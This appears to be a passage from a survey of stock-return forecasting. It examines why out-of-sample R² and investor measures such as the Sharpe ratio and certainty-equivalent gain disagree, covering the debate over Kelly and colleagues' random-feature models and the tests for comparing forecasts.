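The table collects the disagreements and their most likely causes.

| Study | Comparison | Disagreement | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cenesizoglu and Timmermann | Many stock-return models | Many had a higher MSE than a constant forecast but added value | Changing variance |
| Guo and Wachter | 46 predictors of the US market | Correlation of only 0.2–0.3 between R² and alpha | Scale |
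| Cederburg and colleagues | 26 predictors of the US market | Some strong predictors were worth little | Changing variance, low persistence |
| Han | Simple and complex market models | Better statistical models did not consistently earn more | Errors in forecast size |
| Brou and Luger | Linear and nonlinear models of the S&P 500 | Similar accuracy but different utility | Direction against size |
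| Salcher and colleagues | Industry portfolios with rising accuracy | Sharpe ratio rose, then fell or fluctuated | Portfolio formula |
| *Shifting Correlations* | Forecasts of stock–bill correlation | Best model by one loss excluded by another | Weighting of errors, short test |
| *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* | Daily forecasts for US stocks | Sharpe ratio of 6.10 with an R² of −111% | Scale |
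| Li and colleagues | Accounting signals and past returns | Order of profits reversed after costs | Trading costs |

The rank correlation between the two scores depends heavily on which models a study includes. For the seven models in the foundation-model table, the rank correlation between R² and the equal-weighted Sharpe ratio is 0.75. Adding Toto lowers it to 0.48. Weighting the original seven models' portfolios by company size instead of equally lowers it from 0.75 to 0.39.

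The same seven models give correlations of 0.68 to 0.75 with the three shorter histories of past returns. These results are hardly independent, because they come from the same stocks and years and the models are closely related.

Related models can also make a correlation look far more certain than it is. Suppose a study compares ten market models. Five use valuation ratios and make nearly identical forecasts, and the other five use interest rates and also make similar forecasts. One recession puts all the valuation models ahead on both R² and certainty-equivalent gain. Even if the two scores are unrelated within each group, the expected rank correlation across the ten models is 0.76. That would be statistically significant for ten independent models, but this one comes from a single comparison between two groups in one recession. If the valuation models had been ahead on R² but behind on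 the gain, the expected correlation would be −0.76.

Rank correlation also doesn't measure how much an investor loses by choosing a model with the wrong score. An investor usually picks one model, so the order of the bad ones hardly matters. In the foundation-model table, an investor choosing by R² would pick CatBoost, which also has the highest equal-weighted Sharpe ratio. But when portfolios are weighted by company size, CatBoost's Sharpe ratio is 0.32, while another model's is 1.04.

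Even perfect agreement between the R² and certainty-equivalent rankings within one test wouldn't prove that R² can identify profitable models in advance. Both scores use the same returns, so a model that happened to forecast high returns during a long bull market will do well on both. A more informative test would rank the models by R² in one period and compare that order with their certainty-equivalent gains in the next.

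## Random-feature models with negative R-squared and positive Sharpe ratios

Kelly and colleagues forecast the US stock market with as many as 12,000 inputs, sometimes using only 12 months of data. Most of their models had a clearly negative R², yet the largest ones generally had Sharpe ratios above 0.4 a year, which is evidence that very large models can time the market. Other researchers quickly objected. Brown (2025), in *Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans*, counts at least six papers that challenged the findings.

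### Turning 15 predictors into 12,000 features

The data are 14 of Welch and Goyal's monthly predictors plus the previous month's market return, from 1926 to 2020. Kelly and colleagues divide each market return by its volatility over the previous 12 months and standardize the predictors in a similar way. They then turn the 15 predictors into random Fourier features, a large set of random sine and cosine transformations. For each pair of features, they draw 15 random weights ω from a normal distribution and compute

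sin(2·ω′x) and cos(2·ω′x)

where ω′x is the weighted sum of the predictors x. For example, if there were only two predictors, with values of 0.5 and −1, and the random weights were 0.3 and 0.8, the weighted sum would be −0.65 and the features would be −0.96 and 0.27. Drawing 6,000 sets of weights gives 12,000 features. The features contain no new data, but a linear regression on enough of them can approximate almost any smooth relation between the predictors and the next return.

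This regression has far more coefficients than months of data, so Kelly and colleagues estimate it by ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients. It chooses the coefficients β that minimize

(1/T) · Σ (r − S′β)² + z · Σ β²

where T is the number of months in the training window, S is the vector of features and z is the size of the penalty. A large z pulls all the coefficients towards zero. If z is almost zero and there are more features than months, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the training returns perfectly, and the regression picks the set with the smallest sum of squares. Researchers call this limiting case ridgeless regression.

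Kelly and colleagues re-estimate each model every month on the latest 12, 60 or 120 months of data, using between 2 and 12,000 features and penalties from 0.001 to 1,000. The simulated investor's position in the market equals the forecast. They repeat the exercise with 1,000 draws of the random weights and average the performance statistics.

### Why adding features can improve a forecast

With 12 months of data and about 12 features, there is roughly one way to fit the training returns perfectly, and it usually requires huge coefficients. The forecasts swing wildly, so R² is extremely negative and the strategy is extremely volatile. As the number of features grows beyond 12, more sets of coefficients fit perfectly, and the smallest coefficients that do so get smaller. The forecasts then vary less and R² rises. Machine-learning researchers call this pattern double descent, because the error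 falls, rises to a peak and then falls again.

R² recovers even if the predictors are useless. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, by Guo, Huang, Li and Yu, uses a result for features that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If the features have no predictive power, ridgeless regression increases the MSE by a fraction

1 / (c − 1)

where c is the number of features divided by the number of months, and c is greater than 1. With 12 months of data, 24 features double the MSE, 132 features raise it by 10% and 12,000 features raise it by only 0.1%. An R² that improves as features are added is therefore not evidence that the model has found a signal.

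The argument for complexity is mainly about the strategy's profits. In the lecture slides *The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly (2025) explains that a larger model can approximate the true relation more closely, which raises the strategy's expected return. Once the number of features exceeds the number of months, adding features also lowers volatility, so the Sharpe ratio rises. Kelly advises researchers to "use the largest P you can compute", where P is the number of features.

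Kelly and colleagues consider R² a poor measure of random-feature models because, unlike the Sharpe ratio, it penalizes oversized forecasts. They show this by decomposing R² into return and leverage.

### What the experiment found

The table shows their results for heavily penalized models (z = 1,000) and one linear model with almost no penalty. The linear models use the 15 predictors directly, and the random-feature models use 12,000 features. The information ratio is the strategy's alpha relative to the market divided by the volatility of the part of its return that the market doesn't explain.

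| Training window | Model | R² | Sharpe ratio | Information ratio | t-statistic of alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Linear, almost no penalty | −9,764% | −0.11 | −0.16 | −1.6 |
| 12 months | Linear | −3.8% | 0.46 | 0.33 | 3.1 |
| 12 months | Random features | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.31 | 2.9 |
| 60 months | Linear | −0.5% | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.9 |
| 60 months | Random features | 0.5% | 0.42 | 0.25 | 2.3 |
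| 120 months | Linear | 0.1% | 0.49 | 0.13 | 1.2 |
| 120 months | Random features | 0.3% | 0.41 | 0.24 | 2.2 |

In the article's table, 0.47 is the timing strategy's own Sharpe ratio, and the t-statistic of 2.9 is for the alpha. The introduction instead describes the result as a Sharpe ratio improvement of about 0.47 a year over buying and holding the market, with a t-statistic near 3. On nearly the same data, Guo, Huang and colleagues report a Sharpe ratio of 0.51 for the market, so the timing strategy alone did slightly worse than holding stocks.

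The strategy could still have helped an investor who combined it with the market. The squared Sharpe ratio of the best fixed combination is the sum of the market's squared Sharpe ratio and the strategy's squared information ratio. With a market Sharpe ratio of 0.51 and an information ratio of 0.31, the combination has a Sharpe ratio of 0.60, but an investor would have had to know the best mix in advance to get this improvement of about 0.09.

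The random-feature models in the table have positive R² values, so the two scores don't conflict for them. The conflict is clearest for the linear model with a 12-month window, which has an R² of −3.8% and the highest information ratio in the table. That result is also a problem for the claim that more complex models perform better, because with 12 months of data, the linear model with 15 predictors earned about as much as the model with 12,000 features. Kelly and colleagues answer that the larger model still had a significant alpha relative to the linear one (t = 2.5) and a much smaller worst monthly loss.

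They also found that the large models rarely bet against the market and reduced their positions before 14 of the 15 recessions in the sample. They interpret both as behavior the models learned from the data. Banning short selling raised the Sharpe ratio from 0.47 to 0.54 with the 12-month window, so the models hadn't fully learned to avoid bad short positions.

### How the forecast becomes a momentum strategy

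Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, concludes that the model learns nothing from 12 months of very noisy returns, since most of its predictors barely move in a year. With so many features, it follows a simple trading rule whether or not the data support that rule.

When features outnumber months, a ridgeless forecast is always a weighted sum of the returns in the training window:

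forecast = w(1)·r(t) + w(2)·r(t−1) + … + w(12)·r(t−11)

The features affect the forecast only through the weights w. Each weight depends on how similar the predictors are today to the predictors just before that return. With thousands of random Fourier features, the similarity between two months is close to

exp(−2 · D)

where D is the sum of the squared differences between the two months' predictors. Mathematicians call this function a Gaussian kernel. It equals 1 if the predictors are identical and approaches zero as they move apart. The regression also adjusts for similarities among the past months, so that several near-identical months don't all get full weight.

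Suppose each of the 15 predictors moves by 0.2 standard deviations a month, in random directions. After one month, D is typically 15 × 0.2², or 0.6, and the similarity is 0.30. The similarity falls to 0.09 after two months and 0.03 after three. The most recent months are the most similar to today because the predictors have had the least time to move, so the latest returns generally get the largest positive weights. The forecast therefore tends to be high after good recent returns and low after bad ones, which makes it a momentum forecast.

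If the predictors move twice as much, D after one month rises to 2.4 and the similarity drops from 0.30 to less than 0.01. Weights on past returns therefore shrink when the predictors are volatile, and the investor takes smaller positions. Nagel calls the combination volatility-timed momentum. The shrinking weights also explain the smaller positions before recessions, because predictors tend to become more volatile around then.

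With decades of training data, the same method could find earlier periods when valuations and interest rates resembled today's and average the returns that followed. A 12-month window covers only the past year, so it contains no such periods.

Kelly and colleagues also standardize each feature within the training window. *High-Dimensional Learning in Finance* (Fallahgoul, 2025) proves that this changes the kernel and finds average errors of more than 40% in the approximation. Nagel's explanation still holds in practice, because forecasts from a slightly adjusted kernel have a correlation of 0.93 with those from the 12,000 features.

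Nagel then built the momentum strategy directly, without any regression. Its position is

0.05 × (1 / average variance of the predictors) × weighted average of the past 12 returns

where the weights decline steadily from 12/78 for the latest month to 1/78 for the oldest. This strategy had an information ratio of 0.39, higher than the 0.26 of the ridgeless random-feature strategy. Once he included it as a benchmark alongside the market, the random-feature strategy's alpha fell by about two-thirds and its t-statistic fell from 2.4 to 0.9. (His figures are slightly lower than Kelly and colleagues' because he doesn't divide returns by volatility.)

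### Tests with altered data

To test whether the regression had learned momentum from the data or would have produced a momentum strategy anyway, Nagel changed the data so that momentum no longer worked. He added to the market's returns a random series in which a high value tends to be followed by low values over the next two months. Someone who knew the past random shocks could have explained about 6% of the variance of these artificial returns, which is very large by the usual standards. A method that had learned momentum from the original returns should now learn to bet on reversals, or at least stop betting on momentum.

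In the other test, he left the returns alone and changed the predictors. He separated each predictor's monthly movement into an expected part and a surprise, then randomly flipped the sign of each surprise. This destroys most of the predictors' information about returns, such as whether high valuations precede low returns, but preserves how slowly the predictors move and when they are volatile. The table shows information ratios, with t-statistics of alpha in brackets.

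| Data | Random features | Volatility-timed momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.255 (2.4) | 0.388 (3.7) |
| Returns with artificial reversals | −0.193 (−1.8) | −0.432 (−4.1) |
| Predictors with randomly flipped surprises | 0.228 (2.2) | 0.388 (3.7) |

The random-feature strategy kept following momentum in the reversal test and lost money, though the loss is only marginally significant. It did almost as well with the scrambled predictors as with the real ones. Together, these results strongly suggest that the regression wasn't learning how the predictors relate to returns.

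By Nagel's account, Kelly and Malamud (2025) ran a similar placebo test in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, using artificial predictors that moved as slowly as the real ones. The strategy did not work with them. Nagel points out that these predictors had constant volatility, which removes the volatility timing that he considers the source of the profits.

So the two placebo tests don't really contradict each other, since both are consistent with the timing of predictor volatility being important. The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as learning. Changes in predictor volatility are information, and Nagel acknowledges that his test doesn't remove them. But the regression reduces its positions in volatile periods because of how the kernel works, not because the last 12 returns showed that doing so was profitable.

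The distinction matters to an investor because a method that applies a rule automatically will keep applying it after the rule stops working. In Nagel's data, almost all the abnormal gains came before the 1970s. Guo, Huang and colleagues find that the volatility-timed momentum strategy had a significant alpha before 1975 (t = 2.5) and none afterwards (t = 0.0).

Kelly and Malamud also object that volatility-timed momentum isn't a fair benchmark, because Nagel built it after seeing what the random-feature strategy did. The objection is reasonable for the alpha comparison, since a benchmark designed to imitate a strategy should explain its returns. It doesn't apply to the altered-data tests, which don't need such a benchmark.

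### Averaging over the random draws

Another dispute is about how Kelly and colleagues calculated the Sharpe ratio. They computed one for each of the 1,000 draws of random weights and then averaged them. Jonathan Berk of Stanford University objected that no investor could earn this average. The average isn't inflated, because an investor who picked one draw at random could expect roughly that Sharpe ratio, but it isn't the Sharpe ratio of any particular strategy.

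When Daniel Buncic of Stockholm University averaged the forecasts across draws before computing the Sharpe ratio, the steady improvement with more features disappeared. In an invented example of how this can happen, all the strategies have a volatility of 15% a year, and each model has 1,000 draws.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Average return of each draw | 3% | 6% |
| Correlation between draws | 0.20 | 0.95 |
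| Average of the Sharpe ratios | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Sharpe ratio of the averaged forecasts | 0.45 | 0.41 |

Each small model's forecast depends heavily on which few random features it uses. Averaging the forecasts cancels much of this noise and more than doubles the Sharpe ratio. The large model has so many features that every draw gives nearly the same forecast, so averaging barely changes it.

Kelly and Malamud reply that an average of many simple models is effectively a complex model, and they call the benefit of such averaging "the virtue of ensemble complexity". They have a point, because 1,000 models with two features each use 2,000 features altogether. But their reply also means that an investor can get the benefit without a single enormous regression. Averaging hardly changes the 12,000-feature forecasts, so this dispute is about whether larger models do better, not about where the largest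 model's profits come from.

In their abstract, Kelly and Malamud write that the challenges "ultimately have little bearing" on the original theory or findings. They distinguish nominal complexity, the number of features relative to the number of months, from effective complexity, which also reflects how much the estimation method constrains the model. By the second measure, a model with 12,000 features can be quite simple, so the number of coefficients alone doesn't show that it is overfitted.

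### The missing intercept

Kelly and colleagues' regressions have no intercept, the constant that would let a model forecast the average return when the features add nothing. Kelly and Malamud defend omitting it partly because the average monthly return, 0.7%, is close to zero. They also argue that the omission keeps the model from simply following momentum. *Virtue of Complexity* (2025), lecture slides from Seoul National University, summarizes their defense and Buncic's criticism. Buncic added an intercept, changed the method of averaging, and found that simpler models had higher Sharpe ratios.

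Guo, Huang and colleagues reply that the models forecast returns divided by volatility, and that the average of these scaled returns is 0.16, with a t-statistic of 5. They added an intercept and repeated the experiment with 12,000 features and a 12-month window. Their benchmark is the average return over the same 12 months. The table shows the ridgeless model's results.

| | 1931–1974 | 1975–2020 | 1931–2020 |
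|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio, market | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Sharpe ratio, 12-month average | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Sharpe ratio, random features | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| R² of random features against the 12-month average | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| t-statistic of alpha, against the market | 3.59 | 0.97 | 3.18 |
| t-statistic of alpha, with the 12-month-average strategy added | 1.49 | 0.24 | 1.46 |

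The random-feature strategy and the 12-month-average strategy both beat the market before 1975 and did much worse afterwards. Over the full period, the t-statistic of the random-feature strategy's alpha falls from 3.18 to 1.46 when the 12-month-average strategy is added as a benchmark. With an intercept, then, there is little evidence that the random features add anything to a simple average of the past year's returns.

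Elmore and Strauss (2025) reach a similar conclusion. Their random-feature forecasts with a large penalty have a 97.5% correlation with the average return over the past 12 months. They also find that greater complexity doesn't produce high Sharpe ratios or utility gains.

A forecast close to the 12-month average can still be inaccurate, because an average over so short a window is itself a poor forecast. Suppose scaled returns are unpredictable, with a mean of 0.16 and a standard deviation of 1. Forecasting the average of the last 12 months has an expected R² of −5.6% against a forecast of zero. A strategy that uses this forecast as its position still has an expected Sharpe ratio of 0.27 a year, because its position is positive on average and the market tends to rise. Its alpha is zero, so neither the negative R² nor the positive Sharpe ratio is evidence about timing.

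The original model without an intercept is harder to dismiss. In Guo, Huang and colleagues' version of it, the ridgeless strategy's returns have a correlation of only 0.38 with those of the 12-month-average strategy. Its alpha has a t-statistic of 2.96 against the market and 1.88 after they also control for the 12-month-average strategy, which is weak evidence that it adds something beyond both. By contrast, the heavily penalized linear model's returns have a correlation of 0.98 with the 12-month-average strategy's, which explains how it could have a Sharpe ratio of 0.46 despite an R² of −3.8%.

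To see how much the missing intercept matters, Guo, Huang and colleagues subtracted each feature's average within the training window and again fitted the model without an intercept. The ridgeless model's Sharpe ratio fell from 0.40 to 0.18, and the t-statistic of its alpha fell to 1.67. These forecasts equal those of the model with an intercept, minus the 12-month average return, so they isolate what the features contribute. Without centering, a feature that barely changes during a year works almost like an intercept, and its coefficient can absorb the average return.

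Guo, Huang and colleagues also tested whether the actual predictors did better than predictors from the wrong dates. For each forecast, they replaced the training window's features with a block from a randomly chosen period. They repeated this 100 times. They chose the penalty by cross-validation, picking the one that worked best on training data held back from the fit. The average Sharpe ratio was 0.43, the same as with the real predictors. After adjusting for the market and the 12-month average, the real predictors had a lower alpha t-statistic than 97% of the random ones.

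Some of their other evidence is weaker. They report that cross-validation chose the largest available penalty in 48% of months, and take this as a sign that the features are useless. But their procedure held back only one month at a time, and a single return is so noisy that one of the two extreme penalties will often look best by chance, even if the features contain some information. With a 120-month window and a small penalty, the random-feature strategy had a significant alpha over the full period, though not in either half. The full-period alpha became insignificant when they chose the penalty by cross-validation.

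### The same method applied to currencies

*Virtue or Mirage?* (Kilic, 2026), a Federal Reserve study, applies the method to eight currencies against the US dollar. It uses two sets of predictors, one from traditional monetary theory and one from the Taylor rule, which links interest rates to inflation and economic activity. The benchmark is a random walk, which forecasts no change in the exchange rate. Kilic averages the forecasts across random draws before measuring performance, which avoids Buncic's objection.

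With short training windows, the 12,000-feature ridge model's MSE was as much as 97% lower than that of an ordinary linear regression, which had very large errors. Compared with the random walk, the ridge model's average R² across the eight currencies was never above zero, whatever the penalty. Kilic estimates that the average signal in each feature is indistinguishable from zero, and that the best penalty would be at least a trillion times the one used for stocks. A penalty that large would shrink the forecasts practically to zero.

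A portfolio that traded all eight currencies on the Taylor-rule forecasts still had a Sharpe ratio of nearly 0.40 with a 120-month window. Adding an intercept made its returns statistically insignificant. Kilic concludes that the features had been picking up each currency's average drift and not its future direction. This can't be the whole explanation, because a model with an intercept can also estimate the drift, and more directly. But a timing result that disappears with an intercept is weak evidence for the predictors.

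Kilic's average R² also hides better results for some currencies. With the Taylor-rule predictors, the model significantly outperformed the random walk for the Australian dollar, the Swiss franc and the Japanese yen, with or without an intercept.

### What a negative R-squared can hide

A forecast can contain real information and still have a negative R² because estimation adds noise. Suppose a signal now explains 1% of the variance of returns in the same scaled market, with an average return of 0.16 and a standard deviation of 1. A model's forecast equals this signal plus random noise with twice the signal's standard deviation. The table compares this forecast with the 12-month average in the market where returns are unpredictable.

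| | Noisy but informative forecast | 12-month average, no predictability |
|---|---|---|
| R² against zero | −2.9% | −5.6% |
| Sharpe ratio, per year | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Expected alpha | Positive | Zero |

The uninformative forecast has the higher Sharpe ratio because it holds the market on average. The informative forecast has a negative R² because it is five times too large for the information it contains. Dividing it by five would give an R² of about 0.2%. Alpha distinguishes these two forecasts correctly, but in a market with real momentum, a simple momentum rule would have a positive alpha too. Testing whether a complex model adds anything therefore requires including such rules among the benchmarks.

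*Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) tries to measure how much predictability a poorly performing model may be missing. It uses the model's results to derive a lower bound on the true predictability of returns, and applies this method to ridge regressions with up to 20,000 random features. The analysis supports Kelly and colleagues' view that a negative R² can reflect the difficulty of learning rather than the absence of a signal. Even if a signal exists, though, an investor may not have been able to find it in time.

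A model looks very unlikely to learn the predictive relation from 12 months of data. Fallahgoul calculates that a model with 12,000 features would need more than 25 to 30 years of data to learn a relation that explains 2–3% of the variance of returns. Kelly and colleagues' own theory also gives reason for doubt. Nagel notes that in their theoretical example with ten times as many features as months, the strategy's Sharpe ratio is about 0.05, one-seventh of what perfect knowledge would allow. If that is a monthly figure, it equals about 0.17 a year, well below the information ratio of about 0.3 that Kelly and colleagues found in the data.

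Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, works out when a random-feature ridge regression can have a lower squared error than a forecast of zero. The penalty must exceed a certain threshold, and the signal must be strong enough, with weaker signals requiring larger penalties. If the relation between predictors and returns changes after training, the signal has to be stronger still. Laguerre therefore recommends setting a minimum penalty in advance to protect against a weaker signal in the test period. This would also make positions smaller, so an investor who used the forecasts directly would be less exposed to errors in the forecasts' scale.

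## Sampling error in accuracy and utility gains

Two models that are equally good by every measure will still get different scores in a finite test. One will have the lower MSE and one will have the higher certainty-equivalent gain, and these need not be the same model. If the differences in the two scores are approximately normal with a correlation of ρ, the chance that the rankings disagree is

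arccos(ρ) / π

Suppose the investor knows the variance in the market that alternates between volatilities of 3% and 8% a month, and the gap between the two models' forecasts is unrelated to volatility. The sampling errors in the accuracy and utility gains then have a correlation of 0.66, because squared error gives most weight to turbulent months and utility gives most weight to calm ones. With this correlation, the two measures rank two equally good models differently in 27% of tests, however long the tests are.

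A reversal is therefore convincing only if Model A's lead on MSE and Model B's lead on utility are both statistically significant. If only A's lead is significant, A may well be better on both measures.

### Testing a difference in squared error

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the standard test in 1995. It starts from the monthly differences

d(t) = benchmark's squared error − model's squared error

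and divides their average by its standard error:

DM = mean of d / (standard deviation of d / √N)

where N is the number of months. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, values above about 1.65 are significant. If the forecasts cover overlapping periods, the differences are correlated over time, and the standard error has to allow for that.

Even a very good model of stock returns needs a long test to reach this threshold. If the forecaster knows the true coefficients and volatility is constant at σ, the average of d is R²·σ² and its standard deviation is about 2·√R²·σ². The expected DM statistic is then about √(N·R²)/2. With a monthly R² of 1%, the expected statistic reaches 2 after about 1,600 months, or 133 years.

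Measuring utility instead doesn't help in this simple case. Without position limits or trading costs, the utility gain is proportional to d(t) every month, so it has the same t-statistic.

### When the model contains the benchmark

A predictive regression becomes the historical average if its slope is zero, so the regression "nests" the benchmark. As Guo and Wachter's 1/t rule implies, a nesting model should have a negative out-of-sample R² when nothing is predictable. Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, show why with a line of algebra. With b for the benchmark forecast and f for the model's forecast,

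(r − b)² − (r − f)² = 2(r − b)(f − b) − (f − b)²

If returns are unpredictable, the first term on the right averages about zero. The second term is negative whenever the two forecasts differ, and they always differ a little because the estimated slope is never exactly zero.

Clark and West simulated 5,000 return histories in which the dividend-price ratio had no predictive power. With 10 years of training data and 60 years of forecasts, the regression's MSE was on average 0.24 higher than the benchmark's MSE of about 18, which is an R² of about −1.3%.

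Their adjustment adds (f − b)² back to each month's difference and computes the t-statistic as before. The adjusted statistic isn't exactly normally distributed, but the usual thresholds work well. Across 48 sets of simulations without predictability, a test that should have rejected 10% of the time had a median rejection rate of 8% with the adjustment and 0.8% without it.

The unadjusted test also misses real predictability. In simulations where the dividend-price ratio did forecast returns, tests on 30 years of forecasts were significant 19% of the time with the adjustment and 3% without it. Clark and West put the true R² in these simulations at about 5%, but their coefficients imply about 0.2%, which explains why even the adjusted test usually failed to detect the predictability.

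They also applied the test to real data. The stock forecasts are monthly from 1964 to 2004 and use the dividend-price ratio. The forecasts of US economic growth are quarterly from 1985 to 2004 and use an index of economic activity.

| Forecast | Benchmark MSE | Model MSE | R² | Clark–West t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks, rolling window | 18.92 | 19.57 | −3.4% | 0.04 |
| Stocks, expanding window | 18.91 | 19.14 | −1.2% | 1.17 |
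| Growth, rolling window | 3.89 | 3.93 | −1.0% | 2.07 |
| Growth, expanding window | 3.80 | 3.67 | 3.4% | 2.07 |

The rolling-window growth forecasts have a negative R² but a significant test statistic. The negative R² means that these forecasts were less accurate than the benchmark's. The significant test statistic is still evidence that the activity index contains information about growth, which a forecaster with better coefficient estimates could have used.

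*Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability* (Clark and McCracken, 2010) calls the second property population-level predictive ability and distinguishes it from finite-sample predictive ability, the accuracy to expect from coefficients estimated on the available data. People who use the forecasts need finite-sample predictive ability. A method by Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White tests for it with the ordinary DM statistic and normal thresholds, even for nested models, but the model must use a rolling window that is short relative to the test period. Clark and McCracken's *In-Sample Tests of Predictive Ability* (2009) instead tests whether a predictor's effect can be estimated from the full sample precisely enough to improve forecasts.

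The Clark–West statistic is also closely related to the Sharpe ratio. After the adjustment, each month's difference is 2(r − b)(f − b), which is twice the profit, measured relative to the historical average return, from holding a position of f − b. Like the Sharpe ratio, the t-statistic doesn't depend on the scale of f − b. The earlier forecast that was three times too large had an R² of −3%, but its expected Clark–West statistic after 400 months is 2.0, the same as for the correctly scaled forecast. A significant result therefore doesn't mean that an investor could have used the forecasts in the portfolio rule without rescaling them.

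### Testing a certainty-equivalent gain

McCracken and Valente developed a test for the performance fee. They showed that the estimated fee can be approximately normal in large samples under modest assumptions, so a researcher can divide it by a standard error and compare the result with the usual thresholds. In their simulations, the test was accurate in reasonably large samples.

For a mean-variance investor, one way to get the standard error is to give each month a utility score,

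u(t) = R(t) − (γ/2) · [R(t) − mean of R]²

where R(t) is the portfolio return. The average of u is the certainty-equivalent return. The certainty-equivalent gain is therefore the average monthly difference between the model's u and the benchmark's, and its standard error is the standard deviation of that difference divided by √N. As with squared errors, the standard error has to allow for any correlation over time.

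A bootstrap doesn't need the normal approximation. The researcher draws blocks of consecutive months at random, with replacement, until they make up a history as long as the original, and then recomputes the gain. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the gains form a confidence interval. Blocks of a year or so preserve most of the volatility clustering. Each draw has to include both strategies' returns for the same months, since much of their risk is shared and cancels in the difference. The researcher can also use these draws to test a reversal, by counting how often Model A still leads on MSE and Model B on utility.

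This bootstrap treats the forecasts as given. Clark and McCracken describe a fuller version that tests for predictability. It generates artificial returns from the benchmark model by multiplying each month's residual by a random number, keeps the predictors unchanged and repeats the whole forecasting exercise. They show that it gives valid thresholds for tests based on squared errors. One could also use the same artificial returns to estimate the utility gains that a worthless predictor would produce, including any effects of position limits.

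A worthless predictor should usually produce a negative utility gain. With constant variance and no position limits, a worthless predictor estimated from 20 years of monthly data has an expected gain of −1/(2γ·240) a month, or about −0.8% a year at a risk aversion γ of 3. A measured gain of zero is therefore better than the expected result for a worthless predictor.

The main obstacle is the amount of data. Suppose the monthly difference between two strategies has a standard deviation of 2%, which is typical if their stock weights differ by about 44% of wealth and market volatility is 4.5%. A true gain of 1% a year is 0.083% a month. To reach an expected t-statistic of 2, the test needs

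N = (2 × 2% / 0.083%)² = 48² = 2,304 months

or 192 years. The table shows the years needed for other cases.

| Standard deviation of monthly difference | True gain of 1% a year | True gain of 2% a year | True gain of 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48 | 12 | 5 |
| 2% | 192 | 48 | 21 |
| 4% | 768 | 192 | 85 |

With 192 years of data, the t-statistic has only a 50% chance of exceeding 2. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 388 years.

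With 40 years of data and a monthly standard deviation of 2%, the standard error of the gain is 1.1% a year. If one model's true gain is 0.5% a year higher than another's, and the difference between them is equally variable, the worse model will show the higher gain in about a third of tests. Many published rankings by certainty-equivalent gain depend on differences of this size.

### A few months can decide the result

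Suppose a model forecasts a return 0.45 percentage points below the historical average, and the market return is then 20 points below that average. The model's squared error is about 18 squared percentage points lower than that of the historical-average benchmark. In a market with 4.5% monthly volatility, a model with an R² of 1% reduces squared error by 0.2 squared percentage points in an average month, so this one month contributes as much as about 88 average months.

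The effect on utility depends on the variance forecast. At a γ of 3, an investor who expects 4.5% volatility gains about 15% of wealth in that month by using the model instead of the historical average. Spread over a 40-year test, this adds nearly 0.4% a year to the certainty-equivalent gain. If the investor already expects 8% volatility, the positions are smaller and the gain is less than 5% of wealth.

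A cumulative error plot makes such months visible. At each date it shows the sum of the differences d(t) so far, so the line rises when the model is more accurate than the benchmark and falls when it is less accurate. A cumulative utility plot does the same with the differences in u(t). Stable skill should produce a noisy but persistent upward slope. If the line jumps once and is otherwise flat, the result depends on a single episode. When the two scores disagree, plotting the lines together shows whether the disagreement built up gradually or came from a few months.

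Guo and Wachter found that the variance risk premium had an out-of-sample R² of −19.51%, the lowest of their 46 predictors. They attribute such extreme results mainly to the early years of each test, when estimated coefficients were still changing a lot. The dividend-earnings ratio had a high alpha in tests starting in 1926 but not in tests starting in 1946, because its good performance came mostly in the volatile early years.

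### Scoring how reliable the gains are

Goulet Coulombe (2026), in *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting*, proposes judging forecasts by the reliability of their gains as well as the average. The idea is to treat d(t), the monthly reduction in squared error or another loss, as if it were the return on an investment. The proposed scores come from finance:

- The forecast Sharpe ratio is the average of d divided by its standard deviation.
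- The Sortino ratio replaces the standard deviation with a measure that counts only the periods in which the model did worse than the benchmark.
- The Omega ratio is the total of the positive differences divided by the total of the negative ones.
- Maximum drawdown is the largest fall in the cumulative error plot from an earlier peak.

Goulet Coulombe also introduces an Edge Ratio, which compares a model with the best of its rivals in each period. It divides the model's total gains over that rival by its total shortfalls, and scales the result by the number of competitors. A model that ranks second in every period has an Edge Ratio of zero, even if its average performance is good.

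These scores changed some rankings of forecasts for the US economy from 2007 to 2019. For economic growth one quarter ahead, neural networks reduced squared error more than a survey of professional forecasters did, but the survey had the better Sortino ratio, 1.80 against 1.09. For unemployment a year ahead, random forests and neural networks had similar average gains, 20% and 18%, but their Sortino ratios were 4.8 and 0.5. But in a large competition with 48,000 monthly series, rankings by average accuracy and by reliability mostly agreed.

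If the differences are uncorrelated over time, the forecast Sharpe ratio is the DM statistic divided by √N. Ranking models by it is therefore the same as ranking them by statistical significance, which ignores the size of the gain. For stock returns, a forecaster can raise the ratio by making the forecasts less useful. A correctly scaled forecast with a monthly R² of 1% has a ratio of about 0.05. Moving it nine-tenths of the way to the historical average raises the ratio to 0.095 but lowers R² to 0.19%. The shrunken forecast's gain over the benchmark is steadier relative to its size, but an investor who used it in the portfolio rule would gain less than a fifth as much, so the ratios are informative only alongside the average gain.

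### Choosing the best of many models

All the tests so far assume that the researcher chose the models before seeing the results. If the researcher searches through many models, one is likely to beat the benchmark by chance, although this risk is smaller out of sample. In *Comment* (2015), a response to an article by Diebold, Hansen and Timmermann simulated a researcher who tries every four-predictor regression from a larger pool of predictors, none of which works. In-sample, a single regression has a 5% chance of beating the benchmark by a fixed margin. Out of sample, the researcher has to try all 4,845 four-predictor combinations from a pool of 20 to have the same chance of beating it by that margin.

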